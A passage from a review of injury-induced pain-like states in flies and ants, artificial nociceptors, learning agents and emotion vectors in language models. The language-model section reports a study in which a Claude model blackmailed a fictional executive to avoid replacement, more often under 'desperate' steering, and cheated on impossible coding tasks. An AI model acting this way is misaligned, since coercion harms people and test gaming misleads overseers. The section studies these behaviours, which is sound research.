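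Khuong and colleagues made the same cut as Prokhorenko and Smyth, so the rise in jumping over the first week shows how the state develops, but not whether a worse injury makes it stronger. The closest evidence that it does comes from larvae, in which a smaller dose of ultraviolet light caused weaker allodynia.

A worse injury can also make an animal less able to respond. When Vorjans and colleagues burned ants on the foot, 43% of the burned ants were limping 20 minutes after the anaesthetic, compared with one of 30 handled ants. A day later, burned ants spent 61% of their time moving, compared with 79% for handled ants. A burned ant that runs less on a hot plate may therefore be lame rather than less sensitive.

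Cutting the same leg at different points in different flies would reduce this problem, because every fly would keep five whole legs. The *ppk*-expressing neurons lie along the leg, so a cut nearer the body severs more of them. If severed neurons kill GABA neurons by releasing too much acetylcholine, a cut nearer the body should kill more GABA neurons and make flies jump at lower temperatures. Experimenters would need to test several temperatures below 38 °C and count the GABA neurons in the same flies. If every cut had the same effect, the state would be closer to all-or-nothing than graded by the size of the injury.

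### Choosing a cooler place

An injury could make a fly more likely to jump without changing how much it avoids heat in general. Vorjans and colleagues used a method that could separate the two. They placed intact ants one at a time in an arena with one side at about 26 °C and the other on a heated surface. After ten minutes, they recorded each ant's position for five minutes. The 30 ants tested with the heated side at 32 °C spent about 55% of their time there, while the 30 tested at 38 °C spent 39%. The 38 °C group entered both sides about equally often but left the hot side sooner.

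This test complicates part of the evidence for allodynia in ants. Vorjans and colleagues count the amputated ants' extra time spent moving at 38 °C as allodynia, but intact ants already avoid that temperature, so hyperalgesia is the better word. The increase in walking speed, which began at 36 °C, is a better candidate for allodynia, though they did not test whether intact ants avoid 36 °C.

They conclude that their results support both allodynia and hyperalgesia after amputation, but they are more confident about the allodynia. They kept ants in unmarked groups of five, so they could match groups across days but not individual ants. When they reanalysed the data to allow for repeated testing, the evidence for allodynia hardly changed and the evidence for hyperalgesia changed slightly. They think a positive result in ants is significant because workers sacrifice themselves to defend the colony,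 so their pain-like responses might be expected to be weaker. They do not claim that faster walking shows pain. They call the results "far from conclusive" and say only that chronic pain-like responses throughout the insects are now more likely.

Giving amputated flies the same choice, between 25 °C and 38 °C, would be informative. Intact flies would probably prefer 25 °C too, so the useful measure is whether amputated flies avoid the hotter side more strongly. If they jumped more but spent as much time there as intact flies, the injury would have changed the jump more than how aversive the heat is to them.

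Both groups would need to be equally well fed. *Thermosensation and Temperature Preference* describes experiments in which hungry flies avoided heat more strongly than fed ones. If flies with five legs eat less, hunger alone could make them choose the cooler side.

### Relief learning

Flies can learn that an odour goes with the end of something harmful. Flies that smell an odour before an electric shock later avoid it, while flies that smell it after the shock later approach it. Tanimoto and colleagues reported this in 2004, and *Event Timing in Associative Learning*, by Yarali, Nehrkorn and colleagues, summarizes the result. In *Reversing Stimulus Timing in Visual Conditioning Leads to Memories with Opposite Valence*, Vogt, Yarali and Tanimoto (2015) tested whether timing has the same effect when the signal is visual. After a day, the learned approach is gone but about a third of the avoidance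 remains, so the approach is weaker evidence of lasting value.

Researchers call this relief learning, but the name refers to the timing of the odour and the fly's later approach, not to a demonstrated feeling of relief. Yarali and colleagues relate the reversal to the timing of two chemical signals during training, one caused by the odour and the other by the shock. Such a mechanism could turn avoidance into approach without the fly feeling relief.

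Relief learning would still be a much better test of valence than jumping. An experimenter could hold amputated and intact flies at 38 °C, cool the surface while presenting an odour, and test the flies' preference for that odour within a few hours. If the amputated flies approached it more than the intact flies did, the injury would have made the end of mild heat more rewarding. A second group could smell the odour at an unrelated time, to check that the preference depends on the cooling.

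An experiment on relief from heat would not show that an amputated fly needs relief at a comfortable temperature. A 2013 study cited by Khuong and colleagues found that squid nociceptors fire spontaneously after an injury, but nobody has recorded whether an amputated fly's remaining nociceptors do the same. If they do not fire spontaneously, a painkiller may have nothing to relieve until the fly is exposed to heat. Researchers could test for a continuing negative state by giving amputated and intact flies a painkiller with one odour and plain food with another. If only the amputated flies then preferred the drug's odour, this would suggest that the drug had ended such a state. Vorjans and colleagues propose similar experiments with painkillers and learned place preferences in ants.

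### Survival on food containing capsaicin

*Drosophila pain sensitization and modulation unveiled by a novel pain model* (2023) reported tests of human painkillers on uninjured flies. Capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, does not normally activate a fly's nociceptors. The experimenters therefore added the human capsaicin receptor, TRPV1, to these neurons, including those around the mouth.

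Hungry flies with the receptor ate ordinary food for more than three minutes at a time. When the food contained capsaicin, they sipped for about a second, ran away and rubbed or pulled at their mouthparts, then returned and repeated this. Most eventually starved, dying with empty abdomens about as fast as flies given only water. When the experimenters moved flies to normal food after two days, 90% survived.

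The experimenters used the time to death as a measure of nociception. They gave male flies a drug for a day and then food containing both the drug and capsaicin, with 60 flies in each condition. Their best results were these:

| Drug | Main use or action in people | Survival compared with no drug |
|---|---|---|
| Gabapentin | Nerve pain | About 3 times as long |
| Diclofenac | Inflammatory pain | 5 times |
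| Ibuprofen | Inflammatory pain | 6 times |
| Amitriptyline | Depression and nerve pain | 3 times |
| Trazodone | Depression | 6 times |
| Benzodiazepine | Strengthens the effect of GABA | 3 times |
| Morphine | Severe pain | 3 times |

Three drugs that are not painkillers had no effect. At the doses that worked best, the painkillers did not change how long control flies survived on normal food. The results thus depend on something the painkillers do when flies are exposed to capsaicin.

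Longer survival does not necessarily mean that a fly had less pain, or even less nociception. A drug that made flies less active could help them starve more slowly. Flies given the drug and only water could reveal this effect, but control flies on normal food could not because they were not starving. Keeping flies at 25 °C instead of 29 °C extended the time until half had died from 28 to 52 hours. Cooler flies use less energy, which may explain the difference, but TRPV1 also responds to heat, so cooling may have made it less active.

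Even if ibuprofen or gabapentin did reduce nociception, the reduction could have occurred entirely in the mouth. A TRPV1 blocker doubled the time until half the flies had died, from 24 to 48 hours, by preventing capsaicin from exciting the nociceptors. If ibuprofen or gabapentin also weakened the signal before it reached the brain, the fly could eat more without any change in an unpleasant central state. The drugs were present before the capsaicin, so the experiment tested whether they prevent a response, not whether they stop one already under way.

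Morphine's effect is also hard to interpret, because Gibbons and colleagues report that insects have no genes for opioid receptors or opioid peptides, so the drug must act on something else. *Drosophila pain sensitization and modulation unveiled by a novel pain model* mentions that membranes from fly heads bind morphine strongly, but nobody has identified the molecule responsible. Giving flies morphine for six days before the test reduced the drug's benefit. This resembles tolerance in people, but it would also happen if the flies had become quicker at breaking the drug down.

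Counting sips and measuring how much flies eat would show a drug's effects more directly than waiting for the flies to die. Researchers could offer injured and intact flies a choice between plain food and food containing a painkiller. If amputated flies ate more of the drug than intact flies did, and this difference disappeared when the amputated flies' GABA neurons survived the injury, the drug's taste would be unlikely to explain it.

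### The brain's control of nociception

A state that began in the ventral nerve cord could affect more than escape if the brain weighed signals of harm against other needs. Experiments on uninjured flies show that the brain does this, and that it can also reduce the response to those signals.

One route uses drosulfakinin, a neuropeptide related to cholecystokinin, which influences nociception in mammals. Oikawa, Kondo and colleagues (2023), in *A descending inhibitory mechanism of nociception*, found that larvae unable to make drosulfakinin, or lacking either one of its two receptors, rolled sooner than normal when touched with a 42 °C probe. In the larval central nervous system, only two pairs of brain neurons make the peptide, and one pair sends fibres down to the nerve cord. There the peptide acts on the Goro neurons, which trigger rolling. In larvae without one of the receptors, calcium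 in the Goro neurons rose more steeply than normal between 40 and 50 °C.

When Oikawa and colleagues activated the nociceptors artificially, 55% of larvae rolled within two seconds. When they also activated the drosulfakinin neurons, only 11% did. The drosulfakinin neurons with fibres to the nerve cord were active whether or not the larva was hot, so they may constantly suppress rolling. Oikawa and colleagues found no synapses between these neurons and the Goro neurons, and suggest that drosulfakinin diffuses across the gap.

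Losing drosulfakinin signalling would not reproduce the injured state, because larvae without a drosulfakinin receptor responded normally at 38 °C and too readily at 42 °C, the reverse of the pattern in amputated adults. Nobody has yet shown that the pathway works the same way in adults. Activating the adult drosulfakinin neurons after an amputation would show whether the brain can still suppress the allodynia.

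In adults, the better evidence concerns hunger. Gibbons and colleagues describe experiments in which food deprivation made flies jump less from noxious heat, but not if the flies were headless. Another neuropeptide, leucokinin, was necessary for this effect. Their diagram of the pathway shows an amputated fly, but the experiments in the text concern the ordinary jump from noxious heat. Whether hunger also reduces the jumps at 38 °C after an injury needs a direct test.

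Bodas, Demirci and colleagues (2026), in *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict*, put food beyond a zone that gave 75-volt shocks. About 70% of males starved for a day crossed it within five minutes, but few fed males did. Starved males also stayed back when there was no smell of food. Hunger therefore changed how they responded to the shock when food was within reach, rather than making them insensitive to it.

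The decision to cross depends on a small group of neurons in the fan-shaped body, a structure in the centre of the brain. When Bodas and colleagues silenced these neurons, even fed flies crossed more readily. Leucokinin strengthens the response of other neurons to the smell of food, and those neurons suppress the ones that respond to shock. Applying leucokinin without the smell had no such effect. Activating the leucokinin neurons made fed flies cross, but only when they could smell food.

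Courtship may have a similar influence. The review *Insect Mating Behaviors* describes virgin females whose defensive responses to touch weakened while a male courted them and recovered after mating. Leucokinin was involved in this change too.

Replacing the shock zone in Bodas and colleagues' experiment with a strip of floor at 38 °C could test whether the injury affects more than the escape response. Intact flies should cross the strip easily. If hungry amputated flies crossed less often, but crossed more when the food was better, the injury would have made heat weigh more in a decision that also depends on food. Experimenters would have to check that amputated and intact flies walked equally well and could smell the food. If amputated flies jumped whenever they touched the strip, however hungry they were, the test would show only the escape response.

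### Sleep, feeding and learning after injury

Injury affects sleep in flies, but the findings so far don't suggest that the injured state is the cause. *Sleep rescues age-associated loss of glial engulfment* reports that five-day-old flies slept more and in longer bouts than intact flies immediately after experimenters removed their antennae. By the second day their sleep was normal. Forty-day-old flies slept more only during the following night. *Mutations in antimicrobial peptides differently affect sleep and plasticity* also studies sleep after injury, in this case a cut wing.

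The timing does not match the delayed allodynia, so the extra sleep may be a response to the fresh wound. Immune responses could also affect the results, possibly by reducing sleep. In *Immune stimulation reduces sleep and memory ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mallon, Alghamdi and colleagues (2014) increased production of an immune receptor in uninfected flies, which slept less and did worse on a memory test. A change in sleep or learning after an amputation could therefore come from the wound, the immune system or the missing leg.

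Khuong and colleagues found that flies with p35 keep their GABA neurons after losing a leg and do not develop allodynia. Comparing them with other flies could help separate these causes. Researchers could measure sleep and food intake in intact flies, ordinary amputated flies and amputated flies with p35, on the day after the injury and after a week or two. A late change in only the ordinary amputated flies would suggest that the loss of inhibition caused it, while a change in both amputated groups would suggest that the injury itself did.

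The same groups of flies could take a learning test and then a judgement-bias test, with the controls for smell and memory that the experiment on shaken flies needed. Odours would be better cues than tastes, because flies also taste with their legs. If injured flies showed a negative bias and p35 prevented it, that would be strong evidence that the injured state reaches beyond the escape response, since the task involves neither heat nor escape.

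### The vigilance hypothesis

Khuong and colleagues propose that the loss of inhibition puts an injured fly into "a heightened state of vigilance" that helps it survive in dangerous surroundings. Vigilance implies alertness to many threats, but they measured responses to heat and to electrical stimulation of a leg. They also studied the giant fibre escape system, which responds to visual input too, by exciting it through electrodes in the eyes, but their main results give the effect of injury only for leg stimulation. Comparing responses to eye stimulation in injured and intact flies would show whether injury makes the last part of the pathway, which eye and leg signals share, more responsive.

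Repeated shadows would test vigilance in a freely moving fly. If injury raises vigilance, amputated flies should run more after the same number of shadows or take longer to return to food, and amputated flies with p35 should not. A stronger reaction to the first shadow would suggest a more sensitive escape response, while a slower return to normal would suggest that the injury prolongs the agitation.

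Whether sensitization is useful is a separate question, and the direct evidence comes from squid. Khuong and colleagues cite work in which damage to a fin or an arm caused long-lasting sensitization, and injured squid made stronger escape responses to their natural predators. In a 2014 experiment by Crook and colleagues, injured squid survived predators better when they could become sensitized. Comparing injured squid with each other matters because an injury can make an animal easier to catch whether or not it is more alert.

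Tobacco hornworm caterpillars also provide indirect evidence. They bend rapidly towards anything that pinches them, and Gibbons and colleagues explain that a fast, accurate strike can deter a bird. After repeated noxious stimulation, the strike is faster and larger. This makes a protective function plausible, but nobody seems to have shown that sensitized caterpillars escape birds more often.

The fly's sensitivity to mild heat develops too late to protect it while the wound is fresh, which counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. Vigilance could still help later, since the leg never grows back. Flies take off by pushing with their middle legs, and a fly that has lost one may need to start its escape earlier.

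Researchers could also use the p35 flies in a predator experiment. A week after the injury, they could put intact and amputated flies, with and without p35, in arenas with a jumping spider and count the survivors. If the hypothesis is right, p35 should make amputated flies more likely to die but make little difference to intact ones. Another set of flies, kept without the spider, would show whether sensitization has drawbacks, such as less feeding or fewer offspring. If amputated flies survived the spider just as well with p35 as without it, the death of the inhibitory neurons would look more like damage than a defence.

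## Machines with the same properties

Anderson and Adolphs consider the objection to their framework that insects are only complicated little robots made of reflexes and feedback loops. If so, they reason, engineers should in principle be able to build a robot that has emotions. They reply that a robot can reproduce emotional behaviour much as an actor does, but that a robot without central emotion states lacks emotions by definition. By the same argument, an insect that has such states is not a robot. They add that researchers may be able to approximate these states in a computer once they understand how neurons encode them.

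This reply excludes machines that only copy the outward signs of emotion, but not a machine with an internal variable that rises in response to events and then changes several kinds of behaviour. Such a machine is easy to design, and some existing devices and programs already have several of its features.

### A toy agent with one variable

Suppose that a small wheeled robot stores one number, *x*, which starts at zero. Each knock adds 1 to *x*, which then fades with a time constant of 60 seconds. This makes *x* a leaky integrator, like the state in Gibson and colleagues' model of flies that see shadows. Three rules depend on it:

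- The robot moves at 1 + *x* centimetres per second.
- It leaves any surface hotter than 42 − 2*x* °C.
- It enters a door only if the door's shade is below 0.6 − 0.1*x*, on a scale from white (0) to black (1). White doors lead to a charger and black doors to a knock, so a grey door is ambiguous.

With knocks one second apart, the rules give these values:

| | Calm | After one knock | After five knocks | One minute later |
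|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of *x* | 0 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Speed (cm per second) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Hottest surface it stays on | 42 °C | 40 °C | 32 °C | 38 °C |
| Limit for entering a door | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.42 |

The robot's state is persistent because all three effects continue after the last knock. It is also scalable, and a larger state can produce a new behaviour. After one knock, the robot never leaves a 38 °C surface, but after three knocks it will leave one if it touches it within the next 23 seconds, and after five, within the next 53.

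The robot has valence in the weak sense that it withdraws from things. It fails the stronger test, which requires learning, because it has no memory. A fourth rule could have the robot record the average level of *x* in each room and go to the rooms with the lowest averages. Charging could lower *x* below zero, which would give the robot a positive state as well.

The robot can easily include all three kinds of generalization. An overheating motor or a low battery could add to *x* just as a knock does, and *x* already affects speed, heat avoidance and the choice of doors. The state also carries over between settings, so a robot knocked five times in a corridor will turn away from a mid-grey door in another room a minute later. This judgement bias is cleaner than the one in Deakin and colleagues' shaken flies, because the robot still enters white doors and avoids black ones.

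The robot also passes the test that Anderson and Adolphs took from research on the circadian clock. Doubling the time constant extends the period after five knocks in which the robot leaves a 38 °C surface from 53 to 108 seconds, and the period in which it avoids the mid-grey door from 95 to 191 seconds. Fixing *x* at zero removes every effect, and setting it to 5 produces them all without a knock. Changing the rule for speed doesn't affect the other two rules.

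The robot's result is known in advance because its designer made all three rules depend on one number. Researchers who test a fly do not know beforehand whether its behaviours share a cause, so they would learn from a pass how the control of its behaviour is organized. The robot's control is organized the same way, in about five lines of code.

The robot lacks several things that many accounts of emotion require. It does not evaluate events, so a knock from a falling book and a knock from an attacker add the same amount to *x*. It does not weigh *x* against its other needs, and its state has no evolutionary history of helping ancestors survive. It also does not act to lower *x*. None of its rules would make it press a button that reset *x* to zero, though nobody has tested whether an amputated fly would press such a button either.

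### Electronic nociceptors

Engineers have built components that imitate nociceptors, including their sensitization after damage. *An artificial nociceptor based on a diffusive memristor* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes one made from a memristor, a device whose electrical resistance depends on the voltages it has already received. It consists of a 10-nanometre layer of silicon oxide and silver between two platinum electrodes. A high enough voltage moves the silver into a path that conducts current, and the path breaks up when the voltage stops.

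With pulses lasting a millisecond, the device passed no current until the voltage reached 0.6 V, and stronger pulses produced more current. A 0.4 V pulse, which normally had no effect, produced a current if it came within a millisecond after a 0.6 V pulse, but not if it came 10 milliseconds after.

To imitate an injury, Yoon and colleagues gave the device a single pulse of 2 or 3 V. Afterwards it switched on at a lower voltage, which they call allodynia, and passed more current at the same voltage, which they call hyperalgesia. Both changes were greater after the stronger pulse. They occur because some silver stays in place after the pulse and narrows the gap that the next path has to bridge. The changes fade with time, and a voltage in the opposite direction reverses them at once. A pulse of 4.5 V can leave a silver filament that neither time nor a reverse voltage removes, which Yoon and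 colleagues compare to a permanent injury.

They also connected the memristor to a module that turns heat into voltage. It gave no signal at 40 °C but did at 50 °C and above, and hotter plates produced a larger signal sooner.

Yoon and colleagues say the device's switching corresponds to the perception of pain, but their measurements show only that its threshold shifts. In flies, this would be called peripheral sensitization, as seen in larvae after exposure to ultraviolet light. The device does not reproduce the central disinhibition that underlies allodynia in amputated flies.

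The component is a poor match for the emotion primitives. Its sensitization persists and scales with the size of the damaging pulse, but a current has no valence unless something uses it to approach or withdraw, and the device has only one kind of input and one kind of output. These results are a useful check on the fly experiments because they show that allodynia, hyperalgesia, recovery and lasting damage can occur in a component with no central state.

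Later devices use other materials. *A Bioinspired Artificial Injury Response System Based on a Robust Polymer Memristor* reports a polymer version, and *Unveiling the switching mechanism of robust tetrazine-based memristive nociceptors* simulates the same behaviour in a tetrazine-based device. The review *Self‐Powered Neuromorphic Touch Sensors Based on Triboelectric Devices* lists four features an artificial nociceptor should copy: a threshold, no adaptation to continued harm, a return to normal afterwards, and sensitization after injury. A robot with such a sensor would protect a damaged part more carefully than an intact one. Yoon and colleagues suggest uses in humanoid robots, space and the clean-up of nuclear accidents.

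### Mood in learning agents

Reinforcement learning gives an artificial agent a state that can be good as well as bad. The agent learns from surprises, meaning the difference between the reward it receives and the reward it expected. Eran Eldar and colleagues proposed in 2016 that mood works as a running average of such surprises. In its simplest form, each new surprise δ changes the mood *m* by

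*m* ← *m* + η(δ − *m*),

where η sets how fast old surprises lose their influence. If η is 0.1, five surprises of +1 raise the mood from 0 to 0.41. After ten more outcomes with no surprise, it is still 0.14. The mood in turn changes how the agent values its next reward, so the same reward counts for more in a good mood than in a bad one.

Such a mood can be useful because rewards often rise and fall together. If several bushes have more berries than an animal expected, the season has probably improved, and bushes it has not visited are likely to be better too. A strong effect of mood can also make an agent unstable, because a good mood makes rewards seem larger and so raises expectations that ordinary rewards then fail to meet.

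This agent has persistence, scalability and valence, and the valence comes from its own reward rather than from a designer labelling particular events as bad. Its mood also carries over from one option to another. It shows less of the "many effects" kind of generalization, because in the basic model mood acts only by changing how the agent values rewards. Like the toy robot's *x*, the mood is a leaky integrator, and changing η changes everything that depends on it.

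### Emotion representations in language models

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next fragment of a text, usually from a vast amount of human writing. Developers then train it further to answer users. As the model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations that go with a concept to get a vector, then add it back while the model runs. This is called steering, and serves the same purpose as activating chosen neurons with light in a fly.

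In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic looked for emotion vectors in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They then averaged the model's activations for each emotion and removed patterns that also appear in neutral text.

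The activity of the resulting vectors scales with the seriousness of a situation. In versions of a message that differed only in how much painkiller the user reported taking, the "terrified" vector was more active at a life-threatening 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg. The vectors also differ in valence. The largest dimension of variation among them, which accounts for 26% of the total, closely matches people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are (r = 0.81). Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, since even simple statistics of emotion words might show a similar structure.

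Steering the model with the vectors changes what it does. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

In a harsher test, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and learned that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Moderate steering with "desperate" raised this to 72%, and the same amount with "calm" reduced it to zero. Sonnet 4.5 also cheated on impossible programming tasks about 5% of the time when steered away from "desperate" and about 70% when steered towards it, sometimes with no sign of desperation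 in the text. The blackmail trials used an earlier version of the model because the final version too often recognized such scenarios as tests.

The model's behavior changed in kind as steering with "angry" grew stronger. Moderate steering increased blackmail, but stronger steering reduced it because the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as a threat. An octopus that switches from hiding to fleeing is a similar case. Valence alone did not predict these effects, since steering with either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail.

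Valence and intensity are partly separable in other models. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), steering for arousal changed the intensity of a model's text but hardly changed how positive it was. However, steering for valence in either direction also raised arousal.

#### Whether the state lasts

Sofroniew and colleagues did not find persistence. Their vectors follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and they apply equally to the user, the assistant and characters in a story. The researchers also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker was hiding it or discussing something else. It did well on dialogues like its training data. On ordinary documents its signal was very weak, and the passages that triggered it most strongly contained little emotion. They concluded that if a lasting emotional state exists, the model probably stores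 it in a form it can look up when needed.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested for such a stored trace. As a language model reads, it saves intermediate results in a cache and uses them to produce later words. Without steering, each model wrote descriptions of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". Berg and Kaiser then had the model process the same text again and steered it towards positive or negative valence only during the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

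The visible text was identical in every condition, and only the cache differed. In five of the seven models, positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone and negative steering made it less likely, in proportion to the dose. Random patterns of the same strength had much smaller effects. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would avoid, the effect reversed. The design resembles experiments in which flies learn to prefer an odour paired with activation of reward neurons.

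The trace is closer to a memory of a place than to a continuing mood. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the descriptions so that a person called Maya, rather than the model, visited the zones. Steering during Maya's visits changed the model's choice about as much as steering during its own visits. It also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. By contrast, when a shadow agitates a fly, that fly changes its behaviour, but other flies need not act as if they had seen the shadow.

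The trace also lasts only as long as the cache. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a language model keeps no state between separate calls, and that chat programs create continuity by supplying the earlier conversation again. If a program supplied only the text, the hidden effect would disappear. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that persistence may be the wrong thing to look for in such systems, because a model that can look up its past does not need to keep a state active. This is reasonable, but it means that persistence, which was chosen to apply across species, may not apply across machines.

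#### Whose emotion it is

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes the most relevant objection to treating these vectors as emotions. A model can represent fear while attributing it to a character or a user, so a representation of fear is not in itself the model's fear. Steering does not settle whether the fear is the model's own, because a model also uses ordinary concepts to predict text. Evidence that an emotion belonged to the system would have to come from a structure that tracks the system's own history and circumstances. The toy robot's *x* does this trivially, by counting the robot's own knocks, but the results with Maya and Sam suggest that the traces in language models mostly do not.

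Training may be one way a system's emotion concepts become linked to its own circumstances. Berg and Kaiser summarize 2026 work by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, who compared a model's activations during rewarded and punished attempts at a neutral task. The difference aligned with positive and negative emotion concepts and tracked whether the model was reaching its goal. Berg and Kaiser found a similar valence pattern when they compared versions of one model from different stages of training. The pattern was already present after the model had learned to predict text, but it had little effect on choices until developers trained the model on examples of preferred and rejected answers.

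Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, criticize Anthropic's use of the term "functional emotions" on other grounds. They argue that emotions have two functions, to interpret a situation and to reorganize how the whole system works in response. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions for as long as the episode lasts. They accept that Claude does some of the interpreting. But they point out that each step of the model's computation has a fixed structure, and that its emotion vectors change the output as any other feature of the context does. They would accept a sustained reorganization of attention, speed and responses as evidence of emotion, even in a nonbiological system.

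By these criteria, the toy robot and the language model have opposite strengths. The robot's state changes its speed, sensitivity and choices for minutes, but the robot hardly interprets anything. The language model interprets situations in detail, but doing so doesn't lastingly change how it works. Goldenberg and Gross also object that human emotions do not have consistent signatures in the brain, whereas Claude's vectors are consistent. This objection is weaker if the comparison is with a fly, because activating one small group of neurons reliably makes male flies aggressive.

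#### Removing a negative state

One experiment gave a language model something close to the button that the toy robot would not press. Berg and Kaiser told the model OLMo-2-32B that they had applied an "adjustment" to its internal workings, but not that the adjustment steered it towards positive or negative valence. The model could then call a tool that removed the adjustment. It did so on about 35% of opportunities under strong negative steering, 21% under weaker negative steering, 4 to 5% under positive steering and about 7% under steering in random directions.

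The model did not seek out positive steering in the same way. It applied the strongest positive steering to itself at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when Berg and Kaiser had imposed no steering, a difference that could be due to chance.

Berg and Kaiser tested removal in only one model, and their design does not separate the effect of the hidden trace from that of the text. A model that reads its own gloomy output may call the tool because a user would want that output corrected. In one example, the model wrote that it had no personal experiences and called the tool in the same turn. Berg and Kaiser also describe a 2026 study by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg in which a model could press a button to remove a pain-related vector, but doing so lowered its performance on a task. This tradeoff makes the test stricter, and a similar one would also improve the tests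 of painkillers proposed for injured flies.

None of these researchers claims that language models feel anything. Sofroniew and colleagues write that functional emotions do not imply subjective experience, and that their work does not address whether a model could have it. Berg and Kaiser think that behavioural results probably cannot establish experience, and that their own data neither show it nor rule it out.

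### Simulations of the fly's own brain

Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms* calls it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach researchers about biological brains. A model trained on human writing learns its emotion concepts from people, so studying it reveals little about insects. A simulation built from the fly's own wiring avoids this problem.

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of the brain of an adult female fly, with more than 125,000 neurons connected according to a wiring diagram. Each neuron adds up its input, which decays with a time constant of about 20 milliseconds, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. They used the simulation to trace how signals from taste neurons and the antennae reach the neurons that control feeding and grooming, and did not look for states that last for minutes.

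Such a simulation can hold a lasting state only through recurrent firing, because it leaves out neuromodulators and slow chemical changes inside neurons. The simulated neurons leak quickly, so activity in a loop of them could fade over minutes only if the feedback were tuned very precisely. Stronger feedback could keep the loop active, but then its activity would not fade as a fly's agitation does. The simulated brain is also female, so it has no P1 neurons.

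Wiring alone can also mislead researchers, as with the loop that failed to explain lasting aggression in Chiu and colleagues' female flies. Researchers could activate the aIPg neurons, which start that aggression, for 30 seconds in a simulation and record which neurons stay active afterwards. Those neurons would be candidates for experiments in living flies. If none stayed active, the state might depend on a neuropeptide or another slow process that the simulation leaves out.

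The state that follows an amputation may be easier to simulate. It depends on the nerve cord, which brain-only simulations leave out, but researchers have also mapped the cord's wiring. They could delete 40% of the simulated inhibitory neurons in the part that serves the middle legs and see whether weak signals from the other legs reach the neurons that carry information to the brain. If the signals got through, the simulated cord would stay oversensitive for as long as the program ran, without any variable that builds up or fades.

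## Whether these properties are evidence of feeling

A robot that stores a single number can have persistence, scalability, valence and generalization, and few people would conclude that it feels anything. The same properties could still be evidence of feeling in a fly, because evidence only has to make a conclusion more likely. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the properties occur without feeling.

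Anderson and Adolphs leave open whether insects feel their emotion-like states. In their framework, a central emotion state causes feelings in people, among other effects. In other animals the state may produce different experiences, and it "may cause none at all in yet other species". A species could have the state without the feeling, just as a mutation can change one daily rhythm while the circadian clock keeps running normally. Finding the state in a fly would therefore not establish that the fly feels anything.

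### The eight pain criteria and the fly's score

In *Can insects feel pain?* (2022), Gibbons, Crump and colleagues scored six orders of insects on eight criteria. The philosopher Jonathan Birch and his colleagues had applied these criteria to octopuses, crabs and their relatives in a 2021 report for the British government, which then brought those animals under its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The definitions below follow *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023). The examples come from experiments on fruit flies, some of them later than the 2022 review, so they are not necessarily the evidence behind its scores.

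| Criterion | What it requires | Example from fruit flies |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Receptors sensitive to harmful stimuli | *ppk*-expressing neurons respond to heat |
| Integrative brain regions | Regions that combine information from several senses | Mushroom bodies and central complex |
| Integrated nociception | Pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | Neurons in the nerve cord carry signals from the abdomen to the brain |
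| Analgesia | The body's own chemicals, or drugs such as painkillers, change the response to harm | Painkillers lengthen survival on food containing capsaicin |
| Motivational trade-offs | The animal flexibly weighs harm against reward | Hungry males cross a shock zone to reach food |
| Flexible self-protection | The animal tends or guards the harmed place | Flies with a capsaicin receptor rub their mouthparts after tasting it |
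| Associative learning | Learning about harm that goes beyond linking two stimuli that overlap in time | Flies approach an odour that followed a shock |
| Analgesia preference | An injured animal seeks out painkillers | Apparently untested |

Adult flies and mosquitoes (order Diptera) met six of the criteria, which the framework classes as "strong evidence" for pain. Young Diptera met three or four. According to *Insects may feel pain, says growing evidence*, an article by members of the same group, cockroaches also met six, bees, wasps and ants four, and beetles two. Octopuses had met seven. Barrett, Chittka and colleagues note in their summary of the review on the Effective Altruism Forum that crabs and lobsters had met five.

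In her replies to readers of the summary, Meghan Barrett explains that a "high confidence" score means the reviewers are convinced that an animal either satisfies or fails a criterion, though reasonable doubt remains. She tells a reader who asked about rocks that they could receive the highest confidence on all eight criteria, because reviewers could be certain that rocks fail them. She also says that the table of scores does not represent any particular probability of pain.

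An animal can score low simply because few people have studied it. Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, so beetles' score of two reflects missing tests. The fruit fly is one of the most studied animals in biology, so its six points are a poor reason to think that flies are more likely than beetles to feel pain.

Crump and colleagues compare their reasoning with how people judge whether an injured dog is in pain. The dog limps, licks its wound, avoids the place where it was hurt and seeks out painkillers. These signs don't prove that the dog is in pain, but together they make it very likely. The comparison makes the evidence on flies look a little stronger than it is, because a dog also has a nervous system much like a person's, unlike a fly's.

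Crump and colleagues are cautious about the evidence from painkillers, because these drugs also affect how insects move and learn, which could explain their effects on responses to harm. They consider the evidence from drugs for anxiety and depression better. For example, γ-oryzanol, which reduces anxiety in vertebrates, makes fruit flies avoid light less. They call this a possible sign of some subjective experience but not direct evidence of pain.

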